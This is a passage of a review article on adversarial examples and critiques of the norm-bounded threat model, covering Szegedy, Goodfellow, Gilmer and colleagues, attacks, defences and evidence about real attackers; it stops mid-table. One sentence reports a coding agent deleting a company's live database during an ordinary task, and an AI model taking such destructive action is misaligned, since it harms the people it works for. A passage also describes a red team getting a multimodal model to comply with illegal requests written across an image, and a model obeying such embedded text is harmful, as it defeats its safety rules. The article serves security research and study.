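# Critiques of norm-bounded threat models and the turn to unrestricted adversarial examples, 2017–2018

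## Adversarial examples and the norm-bounded threat model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a model that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, for example as an ostrich. Research on adversarial examples grew quickly after 2013, and most of it assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may alter it only within a fixed numerical limit. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and this one is called the norm-bounded threat model.

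In 2017 and 2018, several groups criticized the norm-bounded threat model, which limits the size of the change an attacker can make to an input. They argued that real attackers seldom face such a limit and that it corresponds poorly to human vision. They also built attacks that ignored the limit, such as rotating photographs and putting stickers on road signs. In September 2018, researchers at Google Brain proposed a contest with no limit on the size of the change.

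### The 2013 finding

A computer represents a grey image of h by w pixels as a list of h × w numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image needs three numbers per pixel. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network classifier computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to lower its loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 when the probability is 1%.

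Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier f return a different label l chosen by the attacker. They measured r by its Euclidean length and required that f(x + r) = l and that every pixel of x + r stay between 0 and 1. Because the exact minimum is hard to compute, they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried. For AlexNet, a network that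 classifies ImageNet photographs, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel.

On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about fifteen times as strong, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left about half of them correctly classified. The harmful directions are rare, so an attacker has to search for them, but may not need access to the target network to do so. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, altered digits to fool the first, and increased the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The second network misclassified 43% of these digits, compared with 2.7% of digits altered by random noise of the same strength.

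Attacks on learned classifiers predate the work of Szegedy and colleagues. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace them to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks slightly earlier in 2013. The small size of the changes was new. An early attack on a spam filter might rewrite every character of a message, but researchers who followed Szegedy and colleagues tried to make the change as small as possible.

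### A narrow and a broad definition

That preference became part of the definition. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a correctly classified input plus a small change that makes the classifier fail. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes input data "modified very slightly" to cause an error, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines the term by a small perturbation of a natural input.

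The broad sense, which appeared in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), covers any input that an attacker intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the post, had coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he granted that the original usage was the narrow one but argued for the broad one. Under the broad definition, a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag that Goodfellow took to confuse a vision model counts as an adversarial example, although no clean original exists. The definition also doesn't require the attack to succeed, because if only successful attacks counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by construction.

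Much of the later dispute depends on which definition is used. A model with no adversarial examples under the narrow definition is one that small changes cannot fool. Having none under the broad definition is a far stronger property, because it means that nobody can fool the model by any means.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found three measures in wide use, all from the family of Lp norms. For a change δ with entries δ₁, …, δₙ the general formula is

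$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

When p = 2, the formula gives Euclidean length. As p approaches infinity, the largest entry dominates the sum, and L∞ is the size of that entry. L0, which counts the entries that changed, is more a convention than an instance of the formula.

For example, if an attacker changes a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1), the perturbation is (0, 0.1, 0, −0.3). Two entries are nonzero, so L0 = 2. The Euclidean length is √(0.01 + 0.09) = √0.10, so L2 ≈ 0.316. The largest absolute change is 0.3, so L∞ = 0.3.

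The threat model fixes one of these norms and a maximum size for the change, ε (epsilon). The changed images that stay within ε of the original form the norm ball around it. The attacker can change a few pixels by any amount under an L0 limit, or every pixel by a little under an L∞ limit. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is L∞ with ε = 8/255, where 255 is the number of steps between black and white in an ordinary image file. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 allowed by the usual L2 benchmark on the same images. We can therefore infer little about robustness in one ball from a guarantee for another.

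Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why a tiny L∞ change can have a large effect. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker can raise each input that has a positive weight by ε and lower each input that has a negative weight by ε, which increases the sum by εmn. This effect grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 inputs, weights of average magnitude 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the sum increases by about 9.6.

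### The attacker's problem and the defender's score

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reconstructed what they called the standard rules from more than fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a starting point x with correct label y, drawn at random from the same source as the test data, and looks for the change that raises the loss most:

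$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

In the white-box version the attacker knows the network's internals, including θ. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Either may be content with any error, or may want one particular wrong label. The defender's score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack:

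$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta^{*}) \neq y\}\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, so its average is the error rate under attack. Computing δ* is NP-hard in general, so researchers use the best change their algorithm can find instead. A weak algorithm can therefore make a vulnerable model look robust. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later attacks, all within the same rules, showed to be less robust than originally reported.

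Projected gradient descent is the standard algorithm for the search. It starts from a random point in the norm ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. For an L∞ limit it moves every pixel one small step α in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and repeats:

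$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where Π is the pulling back. Goodfellow and colleagues had taken one step of size ε, the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many, and restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but at very similar losses. They took this as evidence (though no proof) that other methods relying on gradients would not do much better.

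Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At every training step the algorithm attacks the current network, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. In symbols it seeks

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Because the network changes constantly, the algorithm must keep generating new attacks. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. After nine years of further work, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, still reaches only 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The same model classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, whereas the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

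### Why researchers adopted the norm ball

The first argument for the limit was based on the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned in 2014 that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. This argument supports only a very small L∞ limit, not one of 8/255 or 0.3.

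The argument for larger perturbation bounds concerns labels. Scoring a classifier requires knowing the right answer, and for an arbitrary new image only a person can supply it, which is slow and costs money. But if the new image is close to one whose label is already known, one can assume that the label still holds. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning from a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Copying labels this way lets a computer generate and score millions of attacks without human involvement.

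On this reasoning, ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, because a larger ball tests the classifier on more of the space of images. In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called it a common misconception that the aim was to keep changes imperceptible. The same purpose explains the preference for L∞. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s) and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a 4 clearly recognizable, had an L2 length of 4.8. An L2 ball big enough to include the noisy 4 would therefore also include a real 9. In L∞, the noise is smaller than the distance to the nearest digit of another class (0.3 compared with 0.76).

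Even so, an altered image cannot always keep its original label. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, making the original label meaningless. The problem also occurs, in a milder form, at commonly used settings. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that a strong attack had altered within ε = 8/255. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of the images no longer fit their original label. If that is right, the realistic maximum against which to judge the record of 75.28% is nearer 90% than 100%.

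Other researchers treated the norm ball as a stand-in for human perception. Mądry and colleagues wrote that they chose the set of allowed changes to capture how similar two images look to a person, and left more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity to future research. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work that treated Lp norms as reasonable approximations to perceived distance, but warned that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly. Evidence that Lp norms match human vision badly is a serious problem for anyone who wants imperceptible attacks, but it matters much less to someone who only wants the original label to still apply to the changed image.

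Neither reading makes the norm ball a realistic model of an attack, and Goodfellow never meant it as one. In the lecture, he presented it as a toy game, the fruit fly of the field, which was clear and difficult but irrelevant to most practical purposes. He had hoped that a simple idea would solve the toy game and also work on all the inputs that nobody could score automatically. By mid-2018, however, the best results came from methods that trained directly on the score, such as adversarial training, and he reported that the resulting defences did not generalise to attacks outside the ball. Meanwhile, many papers had presented the same game as a security problem, and Gilmer and colleagues set out to test that claim against the behaviour of real attackers.

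### Departures from the model, 2017–2018

The papers that moved away from the norm-bounded threat model relaxed different parts of it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt et al., 2017) put stickers on real stop signs. *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (Engstrom et al., 2017) rotated and shifted whole images, and *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané et al., 2017) altered one region of the image with no limit on the size of the change. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) used a neural network to synthesise images from scratch. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini et al., 2018) proposed the contest.

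| Date | Authors | Assumption dropped |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Eykholt and colleagues | The attacker edits a digital image, by an amount too small to see |
| December 2017 | Engstrom and colleagues | The altered image stays close to the original pixel by pixel |
| December 2017 | Brown, Mané and colleagues | The change is small at every pixel |
| May 2018 | Song and colleagues | The attack begins from an existing image |
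| July 2018 | Gilmer and colleagues | Small changes to a random image are a realistic security threat |
| September 2018 | Brown, Carlini and colleagues | The attack has a size limit and a starting point, so a known label carries over; human judges label each image instead |

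## Whether real attackers are limited to small perturbations

In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the norm-bounded threat model describes anyone who might attack a real system. Their critique covered papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and gave security as the reason. It excluded research that uses small perturbations to study how networks generalise, and some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion. They argued that anyone who studies a threat model for the sake of security should be able to describe at least one real system, with a plausible attacker, that fits it.

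### The rules of an attack game

Gilmer and colleagues treated an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. In this game, the attacker needs the classifier to make an error, either a particular one or any at all. If a real attacker can get what they want more easily without a wrong label, the game doesn't capture the security problem, and a better classifier won't help much.

The attacker's knowledge and the number of inputs they can try also matter. A social network might ban users the first time they upload a forbidden picture, which would make an attack that needs thousands of attempts useless. Security researchers usually warn against relying on secrets, but Gilmer and colleagues quoted an older paper by Huang and colleagues warning that a defender who assumes an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic.

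Whether the attacker or the defender moves first can decide which side wins. If the attacker must commit to a method before the defender builds the model, that method produces a particular distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it or look for its statistical traces. If the defender moves first, the attacker can tailor the method to the finished model, and there is no fixed distribution to learn. Several papers had proposed detectors for adversarial inputs without specifying who moved first. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors with attacks designed around them. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have avoided this cycle. They also pointed out that nobody had asked whether the broken detectors might still help a defender who can respond to each new attack as it appears, as in spam filtering, where the two sides adapt to each other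 every day.

The last rule is the action space, the set of inputs that the attacker is able and willing to submit. It also covers whether the attack begins from an existing input and, if so, who chose that input.

### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five action spaces and looked for a real example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
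| Indistinguishable perturbation | A version of a given input that people cannot tell from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Any version of a given input that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that guards do not notice |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, malware |
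| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The pirate must start from that match because it's the one viewers want, but the changes don't have to be small. Pirates crop the video oddly, add a large border or film a television screen, and viewers put up with the result. Hiding these changes gains the pirate nothing, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. Similarly, someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them must keep the victim recognisable, but visible edits don't defeat the attacker's purpose.

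Non-suspicious attacks involve a person who might raise the alarm. Gilmer and colleagues imagined an advertisement or voicemail that makes a voice assistant, such as an Amazon Echo, unlock a door or buy something. They admitted that this scenario requires extra assumptions. Someone must be in the room and listening, and the device must not reply aloud, because a spoken confirmation would expose the attack however innocent the original sound was. Earlier researchers had made commands that devices understand but people hear as unintelligible noise, and later ones had altered recordings so slightly that they remained 99% similar to the originals. Whether a listener would find a brief noise much more suspicious than a nearly unchanged recording depends on where the device is.

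In the other non-suspicious example, a venue has banned a group of people. Cameras compare every visitor's face with a list, and guards who don't know the banned faces watch for odd behaviour. The group needs to get only one member inside, who can wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The defender never sees that person's undisguised face, so its distance from the disguise has no bearing on the attack. If nobody guards the entrance, the disguise doesn't even need to look normal.

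Spammers and malware authors write their inputs from scratch. A spam e-mail must deliver its advertisement and a malicious program must run, but neither has to resemble an earlier message or program. These attackers existed decades before the research on small perturbations. Operators often assume that a determined attacker could fool a statistical malware detector, so they use such detectors where attackers have little incentive to try, for example to sort samples for human analysts. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition has the most freedom, because he can use any object that opens the phone.

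Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real attacker limited to indistinguishable perturbations, although this action space is the closest match to the norm-bounded rules that the defence papers shared. An attacker might well prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed subtly can still make a more visible change or choose another starting point.

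### Five stories from the defence papers

Defence papers mentioned applications, usually briefly. Gilmer and colleagues took five of these applications and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation over the alternatives.

The most common scenario was an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it and crashes. This attacker has no reason to keep the change small, and the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had put on real signs were easy to see. Making such stickers takes expertise, and they may not work on the model inside a particular car. Anyone can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and signs already fall over without an attacker. Knocking the sign down works against every model, in any light and from any angle, and the model doesn't have to mislabel anything because there is no sign in view.

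A subtly altered sign could be more dangerous than a fallen one, which warns human drivers and soon gets repaired, while the altered sign might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues granted that subtlety sometimes strengthens an attack, but their better argument is that signs go missing anyway and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that crashes whenever its classifier errs is therefore unsafe even without an attacker, and making it cope with missing signs also gives it some protection against altered ones. On this view, a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately is a doubtful improvement.

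Malware involves real attackers, but two defence papers had modelled their attacks as a limited number of changes to a list of features computed from a malicious program. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that attackers would start from a random program in the defender's training data, or care how many of the defender's features they changed. Malware authors already write viruses that encrypt their payload and vary the code that decrypts it. A fallible classifier can still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change, but that difficulty has little to do with a norm.

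In the face-recognition story, the attacker has to impersonate a particular person at a checkpoint. Sharif and colleagues had shown that specially made glasses could fool a recognition system. Gilmer and colleagues argued that if a guard is present, the attacker would rather wear a good prosthetic mask, which can also fool the guard. If the attacker fools only the system, a guard who compares the attacker with the photograph the system returns will notice the mismatch.

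Mikhailov and Trusov had suggested an adversarial licence plate that traffic cameras misread. The driver has some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car for something else. But people can review the camera's photographs, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can contest it, which could prompt a review by someone who can read the plate. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or some fake mud would also prevent a human reviewer from reading the plate.

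Papernot and colleagues had suggested an attack in which a cash machine reads a cheque as being for more than the amount written on it. A bank teller who later looks at the cheque will see the true amount and can reverse the payment. Traditional forgery may work better for the criminal because it also deceives the teller.

These last three stories share another weakness. An imperceptible perturbation leaves the true content visible, so anyone who checks the machine's answer against the input will find the error. Invisibility helps an attacker when someone might otherwise interrupt the attack but nobody compares the input with the output afterwards. Few of the systems in the defence papers clearly met both conditions.

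### Reasons to keep the norm bound

Goodfellow, one of the five authors, gave his own view in a footnote: research on small perturbations is useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and it might later matter for security. The paper takes a similar position, recommending that researchers either adopt a realistic attacker or present their defences as contributions to machine learning.

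In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and seven colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, gave three reasons to study robustness, of which defence against real attackers was only one. They doubted the best-known example of an attacker, noting that people may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Another reason was to measure progress towards human abilities. Models had matched people on many tasks, but small changes that would not trouble an uninformed person could still reduce a model's accuracy to chance.

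The remaining reason was to estimate how a system behaves in the worst case. A system that fails on one random input in a billion will pass a test of a million random inputs about 99.9% of the time, so testers would probably miss the fault, but an attacker who searches for failures may find it. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars, which researchers may want to test against worst-case situations even if they don't expect anyone to try to cause a crash. The same reasoning makes the stop-sign research useful even if nobody tampers with signs. It doesn't justify the norm bound by itself, though, because a search inside the norm ball covers only small disturbances, and bad weather and fallen branches change an image by far more than ε.

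Carlini and colleagues also stressed that it must be possible to refute a scientific claim. If a paper states that a model resists every change with an L2 length of up to 1.5, a single successful attack within that limit refutes it. An attack outside the limit may show that the defence has little practical value, but it doesn't contradict the paper. Without stated limits, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an unlimited attacker could turn the picture into something else or alter the network's weights. Precise claims did make errors visible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports attacks that circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major conference. Given the same history, Gilmer and colleagues expected papers to go on overstating robustness, because the worst perturbation is so hard to find.

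A reader of the 2018 paper pointed out on the blog foldl that a realistic replacement for the norm is difficult to define. A change preserves the content of an image if an observer who understands the task would still put the image in the same class. Specifying which changes qualify would require knowing how the observer sorts images, and that may be as hard as building a perfect classifier. The same reader worried that if "adversarial example" comes to mean any input that the model gets wrong, there is little difference between a secure model and one that generalises well. Another commentary, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, argues that the norm-bounded game is popular because it fits in one short equation, requires no knowledge of any application and is fun.

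Carlini and colleagues conceded that the norm-bounded model is highly limited and that success within it does not imply security elsewhere. They defended it as a minimal requirement. A model that fails against norm-bounded perturbations, they argued, will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. The argument works when the realistic attacker can do everything that the norm-bounded attacker can. Let B(x) be the norm ball around a starting point x, and let A(x) be the set of inputs that a realistic attacker could submit in its place. If B(x) lies inside A(x), then

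$$\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\ge\; \max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y),$$

because a search over a larger set can't have a worse best result. The pirate with the boxing match satisfies this condition: someone who may change a video in any way that keeps it watchable may also change it imperceptibly.

Other attackers don't satisfy this condition. Network intrusion detectors look for malicious traffic using measurements that depend on one another. For instance, an attacker can't change the average packet size without changing the number of packets or the total bytes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites such constraints as one reason gradient-based attacks are impractical in this field. Much of the norm ball then consists of inputs that no real traffic could produce, and a failure there may harm nobody. Even where the condition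 holds, an attacker has to find the error, which may be impossible with a few queries and no access to the model.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much accuracy a defender should give up to meet such a requirement, and the 2018 paper gives his view its own section. The others held that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and carry them over to other models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a single point near each image, and that point has no volume, but on most undefended models it is very likely to be an error.

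He proposed that defenders estimate how often attackers will appear. If a fraction p of inputs comes from attackers, a model's overall error rate is

$$(1-p)\,e_{\text{clean}} + p\,e_{\text{attack}}.$$

A defence that raises the error rate on clean inputs by C and lowers the error rate under attack by D reduces the overall error rate only if attackers supply a fraction of inputs greater than C/(C + D). In an example from earlier work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, one defence became worthwhile when attackers supplied at least 7.1% of inputs, which means D was about 13 times C. If attackers supplied only one input in a thousand, the operator would have done better with no defence. The example also assumes that every attacker uses the norm-bounded attack in question, so the 7.1% threshold can't be used to judge defences against pirates or spammers.

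Gilmer and colleagues accepted that an attacker who needs stealth might still appear, and advised researchers to study that particular case when it arises. For now, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a sympathetic commentary, gives priority to the threat from crowds of internet trolls who try all sorts of silly things to see what happens.

### Evidence from actual attacks

In October 2018, Serban and colleagues reached a similar view after surveying the literature. They found that very few papers claiming consequences for security described a practical threat, and almost none compared the economics of adversarial examples with those of other attacks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems. None of this work had looked systematically at what attackers do.

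For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. Most of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data. In a set of 100 that seemed more deliberately designed to evade detection, the phishers had used decades-old tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos.

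This evidence is incomplete because the experts saw only pages the detector was unsure about. The sample would have missed any perturbation that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged more broadly that nobody can prove a negative, and wrote that real attackers may compute gradients. They called for better forensic methods to find out whether they do.

Two further case studies help explain why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's verdict also arrives late, so a spammer may never learn which layer caught them. In the other case, a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages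 past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but the contest suggests that an attacker short of time would measure it differently. Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. One practitioner they quoted thought that computing a perturbation took few resources compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature.

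Phishing is the best test of whether attackers prefer visible changes, because a phisher has to deceive both people and software. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, assembled about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 that had escaped detection, 1,000 for each of six detectors. Four of the detectors compare the logo on a page with a list of genuine logos. Of the 4,000 pages examined for these four, about 60% had visible differences: phishers had removed the logo, changed its colours, added text or used an outdated version. Some of this may have been carelessness, particularly the outdated logos.

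On the other 40% of the missed pages, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues suspected that some phishers had adjusted logos to fall just short of a detector's threshold. One detector, Phishpedia, matches two logos when their similarity reaches 0.83, and 190 of the 206 near-identical logos they examined for it scored between 0.6 and 0.83. These scores are weak evidence of intent, because any logo that Phishpedia failed to match must have scored below 0.83, and the range from 0.6 to 0.83 is wide.

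The same researchers also made their own alterations to the logos of 110 well-known brands and paired the logos with misspelled web addresses. Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.3% after projected gradient descent had added a subtle perturbation, 35.6% after letters were switched between capital and small, and 11.4% after the logo was removed. A phisher could therefore evade this detector more often with simple image edits than with an optimised perturbation.

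People who attack systems professionally report much the same. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Microsoft team looks for weaknesses in the company's AI products. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions across a picture. Because the team chose its own methods, its results show what works but are only indirect evidence of what criminals do. The team did observe that hand-written prompts for evading safety rules circulate on internet forums far more widely than the character strings that researchers compute with gradients.

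An attacker who computes no gradients might still make small changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who could alter a file at random, keep whichever version the detector scores as least suspicious, and repeat. This search resembles a gradient-based attack and can stay within a small budget of changes. The phishing studies are therefore better evidence against the norm-bounded model than the absence of gradients, because they record the changes themselves. The 2026 paper on machine-learning network intrusion detection systems (ML-NIDS) could still cite no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients, and it considered simple blind changes more practical.

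Attackers are rare in the best recent collection of failures by AI agents (programs in which a language model decides which software tools to use). *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In one of those 62, a coding agent deleted a company's live database while doing an ordinary task. Agents differ greatly from image classifiers, and public reports will miss attacks that nobody notices, but the numbers support the older advice to make systems safe against ordinary errors before worrying about exotic ones.

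Of the five stories, the licence plate has changed most since 2018. Gilmer and colleagues had in mind a driver who wants to avoid a ticket, which a person can review. Many American drivers now object to Flock, a company whose roadside cameras record passing vehicles for police. When software merely logs a plate for later searches, a person may never review a misread plate, so the argument that fooling only the machine isn't enough is much weaker. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reported that people were trying everything from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) described adversarial patterns for clothing and car wraps by the security researcher Bill Swearingen, which anyone on the street can see. *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (Carscoops, 2025) warned that a driver in Florida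 could go to jail for using such a sticker. Because police officers also look at plates, that penalty gives a driver a reason to want a change they won't notice, but the change still doesn't need to stay within an Lp limit.

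## Ordinary test errors and attacks that ignore the norm bound

An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to change it, and can instead submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was open to it, because every defended model still made some errors on ordinary test images. Many of the defences had even increased the number of these errors, which made the attack easier.

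### Attacks without a perturbation

Robust accuracy is computed for the worst-case perturbation of each image, then averaged over the test images. If a model's robust accuracy is 75%, a small perturbation (or none) is enough to fool it on one test image in four, and an attacker who picks the image can use only those.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out how much an attacker gains by repeating an error. If a classifier errs on a fraction r of ordinary inputs, the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find an error and can then submit the same input every time. Over m submissions, the error rate is about

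$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}.$$

The attacker needs about 50 images to find an error in a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate. The error rate over 10,000 submissions is then about 99.5%. To keep that rate to 5%, the classifier would have to misclassify only about one ordinary image in 9,500. Goodfellow doubted that this was achievable for many tasks, because a larger share of their inputs is probably ambiguous.

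Extra test errors help an attacker most when attempts are limited. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits for the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary model. An attacker would therefore need to submit about 63 clean digits on average to fool the defended model and 125 to fool the ordinary one. The difference helps an attacker whom the operator will ban after a few dozen attempts, but hardly matters to one who can submit thousands.

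Even a few failures are too risky for some attackers. In one of Goodfellow's examples, a person who keeps returning to a guarded building in different trick glasses is likely to be arrested. But someone who wants to get a fake photograph past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and use whichever gets through. The attack is also harder if the attacker needs a particular wrong label. Goodfellow roughly estimated this effect by dividing r by the number of classes, so an attacker would need about ten times as many tries on CIFAR-10.

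Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something close to this with "Not Hotdog", a smartphone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog. They searched Twitter for #NotHotDog and found users who had fooled the app with things such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users had no access to the model and presumably no special knowledge of machine learning. The tweets show that amateurs could find errors, but not how many attempts failed, because people tend to post their successes.

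### Visible changes to handwritten digits

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and by mid-2018 nobody had broken the defence within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested it against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. They counted every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, as part of the digit, and let the attacker freely change the rest of the image. This background attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

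A larger ε would not solve the problem, because the changes were so big in every Lp norm that a ball containing them would also have contained digits of other classes.

The background attack took some effort to design. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, drawing a line across the digit at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the model's weights, architecture or training data, and it found an error after a median of six queries.

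Mądry and colleagues had never claimed that their model would resist such changes, so neither result refutes their work. A more troubling possibility is that the defence made the model worse outside the norm ball. Ford and colleagues compared it with an ordinary MNIST model on several kinds of random change, with no attacker searching for errors:

| Change to the digits | Accuracy of the ordinary model | Accuracy of the adversarially trained model |
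|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Pepper noise (isolated pixels overwritten at random) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
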